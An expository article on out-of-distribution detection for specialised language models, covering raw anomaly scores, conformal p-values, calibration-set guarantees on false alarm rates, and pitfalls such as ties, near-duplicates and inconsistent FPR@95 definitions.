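# Out-of-distribution detection in language models: what raw scores, single-layer p-values and votes across layers each guarantee

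## What the detector has to decide, and what a false alarm is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a system's builders prepared it for. With language models, it is useful mostly when a company or research group adapts a model to one domain, such as eye disease or online shopping, and users then send it questions about something else. A detector examines each input, or the model's internal response to it, and either lets the input through or flags it. The operator can pass a flagged input to a person or another model, or decline to answer.

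EYE-LLaMA is a typical specialised model. Its developers further trained LLaMA 2, a general-purpose model from Meta, on about 766,000 ophthalmology documents and then on questions and answers about the eye. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) gave it questions from outside that field, including some from COVID-QA, a set of 2,019 question-and-answer pairs that biomedical experts compiled from articles on COVID-19. They reported that EYE-LLaMA mostly hallucinated. MentaLLaMA, a model for mental health analysis, failed differently, tying most of its answers to mental health whatever the question.

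A bad answer of this kind reads much like a good one, so a user may not notice it. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe, and warns that models can show unwarranted confidence on such inputs. The developers measured the model's accuracy on eye questions, and nothing guarantees the same accuracy on a COVID-19 question.

A more capable model would answer many COVID-19 questions correctly, but its operator might still want the detector. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping assistant, meant for order tracking and returns, that receives a request for medical advice. The operator does not want to pay for that answer or be responsible for it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) adds the case of several specialised agents working together, where one misrouted request can cause errors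 in every later step.

A large model's training data covers a bit of everything, so almost no topic is wholly new to the model. The workable definition of "in-distribution" therefore refers to a calibration set, a held-out collection of legitimate inputs. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, and OOD otherwise.

This definition covers wording as well as topic. Li and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 500 banking queries while keeping each customer's intent. A score based on distance from the usual inputs separated the paraphrases from ordinary queries almost perfectly, so a detector built on that score would reject the paraphrases even though they ask for the same things. A flag therefore means that an input is unlike the calibration data, but the input may still be in the domain and the model may still be able to answer it.

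### The decision as a hypothesis test

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, treat the decision as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the new input comes from the calibration distribution, and the alternative is that it does not. Flagging the input means rejecting the null hypothesis. If the input is not flagged, the evidence was too weak to reject the null, which does not show that the input comes from the calibration distribution.

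Two probabilities describe how such a test behaves:

- The false alarm rate is the probability that the detector flags an in-distribution input.
- Power is the probability that it flags an OOD input.

A builder can control the false-alarm rate but cannot guarantee the detection rate. In-distribution examples are available in advance, so the builder can work out how often a rule would flag them. OOD inputs could be anything, and success at detecting one kind is little evidence of success at detecting another. Li and colleagues calibrated a distance-based score on film-review sentences, and it rejected every sentence from a translation dataset. When they calibrated the same kind of score on one group of banking requests, it rejected only 18% of requests from another group in the same dataset.

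The test starts from a raw score, a number that says how unusual an input looks, with larger meaning more unusual. A raw score of 0.91 means nothing by itself. What gives it meaning is a p-value: the probability that an in-distribution input would score at least as high. Nobody knows that probability exactly, since nobody has the whole distribution, so the conformal p-value estimates it by counting. With n calibration inputs,

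p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026), the user picks a level ε, the false alarm rate they will accept, and the detector flags the input when p ≤ ε.

Suppose the calibration set holds 99 eye questions. A question about COVID-19 scores 0.91, and two of the calibration questions score at least that high. Then p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03, so the detector flags the question at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.01. With 99 calibration inputs, p can never fall below 0.01, so at ε = 0.005 the detector would never flag anything.

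(Gupta and colleagues flag only when p is strictly below ε. Conformal p-values move in steps of 1/(n + 1), so ties with ε do happen, and the strict rule is then slightly more cautious.)

A p-value is valid if, for in-distribution inputs, P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1. Flagging inputs with p ≤ ε therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most ε. Conformal p-values are valid as long as the calibration inputs and the new in-distribution input are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that validity does not depend on the quality of the score. Even a useless score yields valid p-values, but the detector loses power to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

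The false alarm rate is also easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. If 500 of 10,000 requests are OOD, a detector with a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 60% flags about 475 legitimate requests and 300 OOD ones. About 61% of its alarms are false, even though it meets its 5% level exactly.

### Layers, and why a detector might read several

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which updates the lists produced by the previous one. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations, and a raw score can be computed from any layer's activations.

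Researchers measure different things inside the model. Li and colleagues use the activations at the last token of the input. Shaheen and Mendelson take the activations at every token after each layer, convert them into a sparse set of more interpretable features, and average those over tokens. Gupta and colleagues switch off neurons in one layer and count how many it takes to change the answer.

The reason to read more than one layer is that different kinds of unusual input may show up at different depths. Li and colleagues argue that changes in topic, intent and wording may not all be most visible at the same layer, and that these signals can become mixed together near the output. Gupta and colleagues read layers 7, 15 and 22 because these fall near the start, middle and end of the model's processing.

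Shaheen and Mendelson listed the most active features for each of 1,000 in-domain inputs to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and compared the lists pair by pair. The overlap was lower in the early layers and rose in the middle ones, while the late layers had more input-specific features. This is suggestive, but it only shows where in-domain inputs resemble one another. It doesn't show where out-of-domain inputs stand out, because features that all eye questions share might be shared by all questions.

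### AUROC and FPR@95

Papers on OOD detection mostly report how well a score ranks inputs, without fixing a threshold. They usually show this with a ROC curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls. Here is an invented example with 20 in-distribution and 20 OOD test inputs, with raw scores from 1 to 5.

| Flag if the score is at least | In-distribution flagged | False alarm rate | OOD flagged | Share of OOD caught |
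|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 20 | 0.00 | 7 of 20 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 11 of 20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3 of 20 | 0.15 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 19 of 20 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |

The curve starts at the bottom left, climbs steeply, then flattens towards the top right. If the score carried no information, the curve would follow the diagonal.

AUROC is the area under this curve. Equivalently, it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. In the example, AUROC is 0.90.

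FPR@95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, that threshold is 2 and FPR@95 is 0.30, so the detector would reject 30% of in-distribution inputs even though its AUROC is 0.90.

FPR@95 has two opposite meanings. The definition above, which Novello and colleagues use, treats OOD inputs as the positives. Other authors treat in-distribution inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution ones. In the table that share is 0.45, because the detector catches 0.55 of OOD inputs at a false alarm rate of 0.05. The reversed definition appears in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for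 Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), Becktor, Schöller and colleagues reviewed earlier papers and found unacknowledged switches between the two definitions among papers that cite one another. Comparing FPR@95 across papers therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

Neither number gives the power at a stated level ε, which is what someone running a detector needs. For example, in one of Li and colleagues' tests, the legitimate inputs were newsgroup posts and the OOD inputs came from a language-inference dataset. A distance-based score reached an AUROC of 0.84 but caught none of the OOD inputs at its calibrated threshold. A simple linear classifier had a lower AUROC, 0.75, but caught 40%.

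If every OOD input scored at the 84th percentile of the legitimate scores, AUROC would be 0.84, but a threshold at the 95th percentile would miss them all. Similarly, a detector can have an AUROC of 0.95 and no power at ε = 0.05.

### The four detectors

Gupta and colleagues compare four ways of getting from layer scores to a decision:

- A raw-score detector computes one layer's score and flags the input when the score passes a chosen threshold.
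- A single-layer conformal detector converts that score into a conformal p-value and flags the input when p ≤ ε.
- A majority-vote detector runs the single-layer test at several layers and flags the input when more than half of them flag it.
- A merging detector feeds the p-values from several layers into a merging function, a rule that turns several valid p-values into one valid p-value however the originals depend on each other, and compares the result with ε.

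### Three claims that go by the name of guarantee

A statement such as "the false alarm rate is at most 5%" can mean that the rate is at most 5% on average over calibration sets, that it is at most 5% for the calibration set in hand, or that a rate of at most 5% was observed on a test set.

Validity bounds the false alarm rate only on average. The probability in P(p ≤ ε) ≤ ε covers the draw of both the calibration set and the new input. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with many researchers, each with their own calibration set. Their average false alarm rate is at most ε, but one researcher's rate may be higher, and it stays higher for as long as they keep the same calibration set.

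For independent inputs and a score without ties, the true false alarm rate varies across calibration sets of size n according to a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)ε rounded down. With ε = 0.1 and 100 calibration inputs, the chance of a true rate above 0.15 is about one in eighteen. With 1,600 inputs, even a rate above 0.12 is very unlikely. Smaller levels need more data. Bates and colleagues note that at ε = 0.01, a rate above 0.015 remains quite possible with 1,600 inputs.

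A bound on the false alarm rate for the calibration set in hand has to account for this luck. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values upwards so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, that set's false alarm rate is at most t at every threshold t. The user chooses δ, say 0.1. There is still a chance of up to δ that the bound fails for the set drawn, and the user can't tell from the set itself whether it has. If the bound does hold, it continues to hold for as long as legitimate inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

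The adjustment reduces the test's power to detect out-of-distribution inputs. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 0.1, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so an input that the ordinary test would flag at ε = 0.03 is no longer flagged.

An observed false alarm rate does not by itself bound the true rate. If a detector flags 8 of 200 in-distribution test inputs, the observed rate is 4%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 2% to 8%. A raw-score detector can have a low observed rate even though no theorem guarantees it. A conformal detector's observed rate can exceed ε on a test set without contradicting its theorem, because the theorem bounds an average rate.

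Novello and colleagues show the size of the effect on a large collection of house-number images. They split it into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and set the level at 0.1. For each set, they measured the false alarm rate on the more than 520,000 images outside it. The 53 rates were scattered around 0.1 and closely matched the Beta distribution.

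## Raw scores: how they are computed and what a threshold on them promises

Four raw scores are common baselines, and Gupta and colleagues added a fifth designed for language models. Many papers define their scores so that larger means more normal. The formulas below reverse the sign of those scores, so that larger always means more anomalous.

### Scores from the model's outputs

A classifier's last step produces one number per class, called a logit. Write the logits for input x as f₁(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

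pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the largest of these probabilities. The corresponding raw score is 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x), which requires only the model's outputs and no reference data.

The probability is misleading if read literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The classifier was usually even more confident on real digits, so the score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Results on text varied. For a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics, the score separated posts on those topics from posts on five others with an AUROC of 0.75.

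Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9, 3 and 1 give a top probability of 0.997, and so do logits of 5, −1 and −3. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T),

where T is a constant, usually 1. The two sets of logits above have energies of about −9 and −5, so the second input looks more unusual. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of images with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. In their main test, a classifier of everyday objects faced six sets of OOD images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Switching from softmax to energy cut the share of OOD images accepted from 51% to 33% on average. AUROC fell on two of the six sets, though, so energy is not always the better choice.

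Both scores also apply to a language model if we treat each possible next token as a class. Their meaning changes somewhat, because a low top probability may only mean that several next words would fit.

### Distances between activations

The next two scores compare the input's activations with those of reference inputs from the domain. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance. Let h(x) be the list of d activations that a layer produces for x. The builder computes the mean μ_c of the reference activations for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the activations vary together around those means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean:

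min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The factor Σ⁻¹ makes a shift count for more in directions where reference inputs vary little. Suppose one activation has variance 100, another has variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. A shift of 5 in the first adds 0.25 to the score, while the same shift in the second adds 25. A model that writes free text has no class labels, so the simplest version of the score uses a single mean.

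*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes et al., 2022) points out that inverting Σ takes on the order of d³ operations and becomes unreliable when data are scarce. The inversion happens only once, in advance, so the data requirement is usually harder to meet. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, d is 4,096, so with 4,096 reference inputs or fewer, Σ has no inverse, and the builder has to compress the activations or stabilise the estimate.

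The Mahalanobis score suits activations that form a roughly Gaussian cloud around each mean. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this on an image classifier and found that the activations for each class were not Gaussian. They proposed a score without that assumption. They rescale the new input's activation list and every stored reference list to length 1, and the score is the distance from the new list to its k-th nearest reference list. They used k = 50 for a dataset with 10 classes and k = 200 for one with 100.

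On the same classifier, again with 95% of in-distribution images accepted, the nearest-neighbour score let through 29% of OOD images on average and the Mahalanobis score 38%. Which score did better depended on the type of image. On photographs of house numbers, the nearest-neighbour score let through 28% and the Mahalanobis score 9%. On photographs of places, the figures were 48% and 84%. A builder who doesn't know what OOD inputs will arrive can't tell from such averages which score will work better.

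### Dropout tolerance

The score that Gupta and colleagues designed measures how much damage an answer survives. For one layer and one input, it works like this:

1. The model answers the question normally.
2. The detector lists the 30 neurons in the layer that were most active at the last token of the answer.
3. It switches off five of them and has the model answer again.
4. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether the new answer still means the same as the original.
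5. If it does, the detector switches off five more and repeats the test, up to a cap of 30.

The dropout tolerance is the fraction of the layer's neurons that were off when the answer changed. The raw score is one minus that fraction. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, if the answer changes when 15 are off, the score is 1 − 15/4,096, or about 0.9963.

(Anyone reimplementing this has two details to settle. The published pseudocode exits the loop before reaching 30 neurons, although the text describes switching off all 30. A footnote also sorts the list from least to most active, in which case the first five to go are the least active of the 30.)

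A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, and the model spreads each concept over many neurons. Gupta and colleagues base the score on the hypothesis that a specialised model stores its own domain more redundantly than other subjects. If so, losing a few neurons should leave an answer about the eye intact but change an answer about something else.

In the paper's own data, the score also varies with the format of the question. At layer 15 of EYE-LLaMA, disturbing at most 10 neurons changed the model's answers to 500 eye questions, about 41% of which were multiple-choice. Another 54 answers changed only after 30 to 50 neurons were disturbed, and about 10% of those questions were multiple-choice. Switching from one option to another may take less disturbance than changing the meaning of a written explanation. If a calibration set contained few multiple-choice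 questions, an ordinary multiple-choice question about the eye could get an unusual score.

Gupta and colleagues leave the score undefined when an answer never changes within the cap. This happened for 9% of the EYE-LLaMA calibration questions at layer 7, 26% at layer 15 and 44% at layer 22.

The five scores differ greatly in how long they take to compute. Li and colleagues timed three of them against a single pass through the model, which took 9.6 milliseconds.

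| Raw score | What it reads | What the builder prepares | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Outputs | Nothing | 0.6% more time |
| Energy | Outputs | Nothing | 0.9% more time |
| Mahalanobis distance | One layer's activations | Means and inverse covariance | 3.6% more time |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | One layer's activations | Stored reference activations | One search through the store |
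| Dropout tolerance | One layer's activations and the full answer | Access to a judge model | Up to six more answers and six judgements per layer |

Sun and colleagues note that approximate search methods take milliseconds even with billions of stored items. Dropout tolerance at three layers can require 18 extra answers, and it can't save the computation used to answer an unsupported question, because it starts from the finished answer.

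### Why a threshold on a raw score promises nothing by itself

The operator has to pick a threshold above which the detector flags the input, and the definitions above don't determine it. The scale of a raw score is arbitrary. Squaring a distance or doubling an energy leaves the ranking of inputs and the AUROC unchanged, but it changes the threshold needed to flag the same inputs. The distribution of in-distribution scores is also unknown, as Bates and colleagues point out, so nobody can say in advance how often in-distribution inputs will exceed a given threshold.

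If the activations are exactly Gaussian, with a known mean and covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The operator can then look up the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, which is about 4,246 when d is 4,096. But real activations can fail the Gaussian assumption, as Sun and colleagues found, and then this threshold can give almost any false alarm rate.

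In an invented example, two layers of one model both produce normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 10, and OOD inputs score 20 points higher on average than in-distribution ones at each layer. The layers differ only in the overall level of their scores.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average in-distribution score | 40 | 55 |
| Average OOD score | 60 | 75 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
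| False alarm rate at a threshold of 60 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| Power at a threshold of 60 | 50% | 93% |
| Threshold with a 5% false alarm rate | 56.4 | 71.4 |
| Power at that threshold | 64% | 64% |

The two layers separate the inputs equally well. Layer B appears more sensitive and layer A more conservative only because they share a threshold of 60.

Suppose, for example, that a detector using the dropout score flags every input whose answer changes when 30 or fewer neurons are dropped. The layers of LLaMA 2 all have the same width, so this is the same numerical threshold at each layer. Based on the figures Gupta and colleagues report, the detector would flag 91% of legitimate eye questions at layer 7, 74% at layer 15 and 56% at layer 22.

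A stricter threshold may not lower the dropout score's false alarm rate enough, because the score takes only six values. On a subset of the eye questions, turning off 10 neurons at layer 15 was enough to change 59% of answers. The only stricter rule flags inputs whose answers change after the first five neurons are turned off. If more than 5% of legitimate answers change at that point, no threshold on this score achieves a 5% false alarm rate, except one that flags nothing.

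Li and colleagues ran into the scale problem with a trained linear score that always lies between 0 and 1. A fixed cut-off could be far too cautious because the score's typical values varied across datasets and models. Tuning the cut-off on known OOD inputs sets the detection rate for those inputs but doesn't bound the false alarm rate on new legitimate ones.

### The 95th percentile almost supplies the guarantee

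A simple remedy is to score some held-out in-distribution inputs and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. Sun and colleagues describe setting the threshold so that about 95% of in-distribution data pass, and Liu and colleagues use in-distribution data similarly.

Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores comes close to guaranteeing a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose the detector flags anything above the 95th smallest of 100 calibration scores. If there are no ties, a new in-distribution input is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks, and six of them lie above the threshold. The false alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets, is 6/101, or 5.9%. With 1,000 calibration scores it is 5.1%. Li and colleagues state the general bound for their percentile threshold as ε + 1/(n + 1), where ε is the target rate and n is the number of calibration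 scores. Raising the threshold to the next calibration score removes the excess over the target. With 100 scores, the rate drops to 5/101, just under 5%.

Whether a raw score has a guarantee on false alarms depends on how the operator sets the threshold. Gupta and colleagues describe their raw-score baseline as having no such guarantee. The same dropout score would have one with a corrected percentile threshold, so their description is right only for thresholds chosen in other ways.

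The calibration inputs must be separate from the reference inputs used to build the score. The 2025 paper *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* instead computes nearest-neighbour distances for the reference data itself, sets the threshold at their (1 − α) quantile, and calls α a type 1 error threshold, meaning a false alarm rate. If the model was trained on those data, their activations may lie closer together than those of new inputs from the same domain, in which case the true false alarm rate will exceed α.

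A threshold on the Mahalanobis score can fail badly if it is set on the same data used to estimate the mean and covariance. Suppose there are 5,000 reference inputs with 4,096 activations each, and a single mean is estimated for all of them. Scored with their own mean and covariance, these inputs average exactly 4,096, and none can score above 4,999. New inputs from the same distribution, if it is Gaussian, average about 22,700, so a threshold taken from the reference inputs would flag practically every legitimate request.

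### A bound for every threshold at once

A percentile threshold controls the false alarm rate on average over calibration sets, and only if the operator fixes the percentile before looking at the scores. Many operators would rather compare several thresholds on the scores before choosing one. The adjustment that Bates and colleagues make to p-values also works for any raw score, and it bounds the false alarm rate at every threshold at once.

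Suppose i of the n calibration scores are at or above a threshold τ, so the observed false alarm rate is i/n. The method replaces this rate with a larger number, b_{i+1}. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false alarm rate is at most b_{i+1} for every τ simultaneously, so the operator can try as many thresholds as they like.

The same numbers work for every score. Setting a threshold at each calibration score, from the highest down, gives n thresholds whose true false alarm rates are unknown. But if the score has no ties, these rates are distributed exactly like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then sorted, whichever score is used. We can therefore calculate limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all n rates are within their limits. A threshold between two calibration scores has a true rate no higher than that of the next calibration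 score down, so the index is i + 1. The bound also holds for scores with ties, such as dropout tolerance.

Several formulas give suitable limits. The DKWM inequality, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer, Wolfowitz and Massart, adds the same margin everywhere:

bᵢ = i/n + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), or 1 if that is smaller.

Bates and colleagues prefer limits that are tight where the false alarm rate is low, since that is where detectors operate. One such choice, the generalised Simes inequality, is

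bᵢ = 1 − [δ · (n+1−i)(n−i)⋯(n+2−i−k) / (n(n−1)⋯(n−k+1))]^(1/k), with k = n/2.

For 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 0.1, the two formulas give these bounds:

| Calibration scores at or above the threshold | Observed rate | Simes bound | DKWM bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 7.4% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 14.3% | 14.0% |

Bates and colleagues give the DKWM figure for the first row as above 10%, but their formula gives 4.0%. They also describe a version computed by simulation, which follows the Simes limits at very low rates and is tighter elsewhere. Novello and colleagues found that this version was the tightest of those that hold exactly for a finite calibration set.

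An operator who wants 90% confidence that the true false alarm rate is at most 5% can use the Simes column and choose any threshold with at most 32 calibration scores at or above it. This limit would be about 40 if the threshold's rank were fixed in advance, but the Simes column lets the operator choose it afterwards. The ordinary percentile rule, which gives no guarantee for the particular calibration set, allows about 50. In the invented example with two layers, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 3.2% reduces the power from 64% to about 56%.

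Novello and colleagues instead measured how the correction changes AUROC. They recomputed the AUROC of 18 scores on image benchmarks, using the corrected false alarm rates with δ = 0.01, and most lost between one and two percentage points. For example, the nearest-neighbour score fell from 90.7% to 89.7% on one of the harder tests. These small losses understate the correction's effect at low false alarm rates, because AUROC averages over all rates, including high ones that no operator would accept. When the observed rate is 5%, the Simes bound above is almost 50% higher than that rate.

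The bound also requires the calibration inputs to be independent draws from the in-distribution source, which is a slightly stronger assumption than the exchangeability needed for the percentile rule's average guarantee. Several questions from the same conversation would not be independent.

A builder can therefore have a false alarm guarantee without computing a p-value. Bates and colleagues prefer p-values because they are more versatile. This matters once a detector uses several layers, because a p-value of 0.03 has the same meaning at layers A and B, unlike a raw score of 60.

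## Calibrating one layer: the conformal p-value and its guarantee

Conformal p-values can be compared across layers because they depend only on where an input ranks among the calibration inputs. The usual way to compute them is inductive conformal anomaly detection, which Laxhammar and Falkman (2015) introduced in *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* to find unusual vessel tracks without an ad hoc alarm threshold. The score is the only design choice in their method, so the same steps apply to a language model's activations.

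*Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012), by the same two researchers, describes an older version that scores every stored example again whenever a new one arrives. With 1,000 stored examples, each new input requires 1,001 score calculations. The inductive version fits the score once and then needs one calculation per input.

### The procedure

1. Collect in-distribution inputs and split them at random into two parts. The first part is the reference data, or "proper training set" in the terms of *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). The second part is the calibration set.
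2. Fix the score. This means choosing the layer and the formula, and using the reference data to estimate anything the formula needs, such as a mean and covariance.
3. Score the n calibration inputs and store the results.
4. Score the new input. Count the calibration scores that are at least as large, add one, and divide by n + 1. The result is the p-value.
5. Flag the input if p ≤ ε.

Li and colleagues put 70% of their in-distribution data into the first part and 10% into the calibration set. They kept the remaining 20% to measure the false alarm rate.

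Here is an invented calibration set of 19 scores, sorted:

3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.0, 4.1, 4.4, 4.7, 4.9, 5.0, 5.2, 5.5, 5.6, 5.9, 6.3, 6.4, 7.0, 7.7, 8.2, 9.6

| Score of the new input | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value | Flag at ε = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 9 | 10/20 = 0.50 | No |
| 8.0 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | No |
| 9.9 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Yes |
| 40.0 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Yes |

The last two inputs get the same p-value, although one is barely above the calibration scores and the other is far above them. With so few calibration inputs, a single stray one can also change the result. If the largest calibration score were 45 instead of 9.6, the input scoring 40 would get p = 0.10 and pass. An OOD question left in the calibration set by mistake could easily have this effect.

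Gupta and colleagues flag an input only when its p-value is strictly below ε, so a detector with 19 calibration inputs would never flag anything at ε = 0.05.

### Why the false alarm rate is at most ε

Call the calibration scores S₁, …, Sₙ and the new input's score Sₙ₊₁. The new score is at least as large as itself, so the "plus one" in the p-value simply counts the new input along with the others:

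p = (number of i from 1 to n + 1 with Sᵢ ≥ Sₙ₊₁) / (n + 1).

We could treat any of the n + 1 inputs as the new one, so we define pⱼ for each in the same way, with Sⱼ in place of Sₙ₊₁.

For any level t, the group of inputs with pⱼ ≤ t has at most t(n + 1) members, whatever the scores are. Every member scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring one, so the count in the lowest-scoring member's p-value includes the whole group. That p-value is at most t, so the count, and therefore the group's size, is at most t(n + 1).

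If the new input is in-distribution, exchangeability makes all n + 1 inputs equally likely to belong to this group. The chance that the new one belongs to it is therefore the expected size of the group divided by n + 1:

P(p ≤ t) = E[number of j with pⱼ ≤ t] / (n + 1) ≤ t.

With 19 calibration scores and t = 0.05, at most one of the 20 inputs can have a p-value at or below t, and the probability that it is the new input is at most 1/20. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) uses the same averaging step in one of its proofs.

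Without the "plus one", an in-distribution input that outscored the whole calibration set would get p = 0, and the detector would flag it at every level, however small. If there are no ties, an in-distribution input outscores the whole set with probability 1/(n + 1).

The bound on the group's size holds for any list of numbers. Exchangeability is needed only for the next step, where it makes all the inputs equally likely to belong to the group. Neither step depends on how good the score is, so even a useless score gives valid p-values. If a score gives every input the same number, every p-value is 1 and the detector never flags anything. If it gives each input a random number, the detector flags in-distribution and OOD inputs equally often. The builder may even train the score on known OOD examples, as Li and colleagues do with their linear score, because the proof only requires the calibration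 inputs and the new in-distribution input to be exchangeable.

### What can break exchangeability

Angelopoulos and colleagues require the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable conditional on the data used to build the score. A random split of the data usually makes the calibration inputs exchangeable with one another, but it can't make them exchangeable with later requests, which may come from different users or concern different topics.

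The score depends on the language model, so the model's developers must also keep the calibration inputs out of its fine-tuning data. The dropout score depends on a judge model too, so updating the judge after calibration changes the score. Choosing the layer based on the calibration scores also breaks the condition.

A conformal p-value remains valid when the score is random, as long as every input gets its own independent draw. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (*iDECODe*, 2022) score an image by applying random transformations and measuring how the model's output responds. They draw new transformations for every calibration and test image, and prove that the p-values are valid. The same reasoning applies to scores computed from a language model's sampled answers, provided the sampling settings are the same for calibration and test inputs.

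Near-duplicates in the calibration set are a less obvious problem. Suppose the 1,000 calibration inputs are 100 questions that the operator logged ten times each, with almost identical wording. A new question that outscores all of them gets p = 1/1,001, just below 0.001. But a legitimate question has about a 1 in 101 chance of outscoring 100 others, so at ε = 0.001 the actual false alarm rate is about 1%, ten times ε. Keeping one copy of each question fixes this, provided the operator also counts repeated questions only once in live traffic.

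### How small a p-value can get

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). To flag anything at level ε, the detector needs 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε, or n ≥ 1/ε − 1. The minimum is 19 calibration inputs for ε = 0.05, 99 for ε = 0.01 and 999 for ε = 0.001. At these minimum sizes, the detector flags only inputs that score higher than every calibration input.

Kaur and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the p-value of an in-distribution input is equally likely to be any of 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. The false alarm rate is then exactly ℓ/(n + 1), where ℓ is (n + 1)ε rounded down. Gupta and colleagues describe the p-value as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which isn't quite right, although the bound they draw from it is correct.

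The rounding has an odd effect at small levels. For ε = 0.01:

| Calibration inputs | Calibration scores that may match or exceed a flagged input's score | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | No input can be flagged | 0% |
| 99 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 150 | 0 | 0.66% |
| 198 | 0 | 0.50% |
| 199 | At most 1 | 1.00% |
| 999 | At most 9 | 1.00% |

Going from 99 calibration inputs to 198 lowers the false-alarm rate below the 1% the operator asked for, so the detector loses power. A 199th input restores the rate to 1%. Choosing n so that (n + 1)ε is a whole number avoids this loss.

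Setting aside a calibration set leaves fewer inputs for fitting the score. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe methods that use the same data for both. In the cross-conformal method, for example, the builder divides the data into several folds, fits the score on all but one, and scores the inputs in the fold left out. Repeating this for every fold gives every input a calibration score, which allows smaller p-values. However, the exact guarantee proved above no longer holds, and for some versions the guarantee is only approximate. Their software can also fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores, which allows arbitrarily small p-values but gives no finite-sample guarantee.

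### Ties

The proof above allows ties, which can only lower the false alarm rate below ℓ/(n + 1), because counting the tied calibration scores makes the p-value larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rate is at least ε − 1/(n + 1), minus the probability that the new score ties with some calibration score. Ties are rare for a distance computed from thousands of activations, so the rate is close to ε. If a score takes only a few distinct values, a tie is almost certain and this lower bound is useless.

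Dropout tolerance, with only six possible values, is such a score. Suppose that for 30 of 99 calibration questions the answer changes after the first five neurons, giving those questions the highest possible score. A new input with the same score gets

p = (1 + 30)/100 = 0.31.

No input can get a smaller p-value. The detector flags nothing at ε = 0.05, or even at ε = 0.30, so its false alarm rate and its power are both zero. A larger calibration set won't help, because the smallest p-value settles near the share of legitimate questions that have the top score.

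Thresholds on the raw dropout score run into the same limit, so converting the score to a p-value doesn't help.

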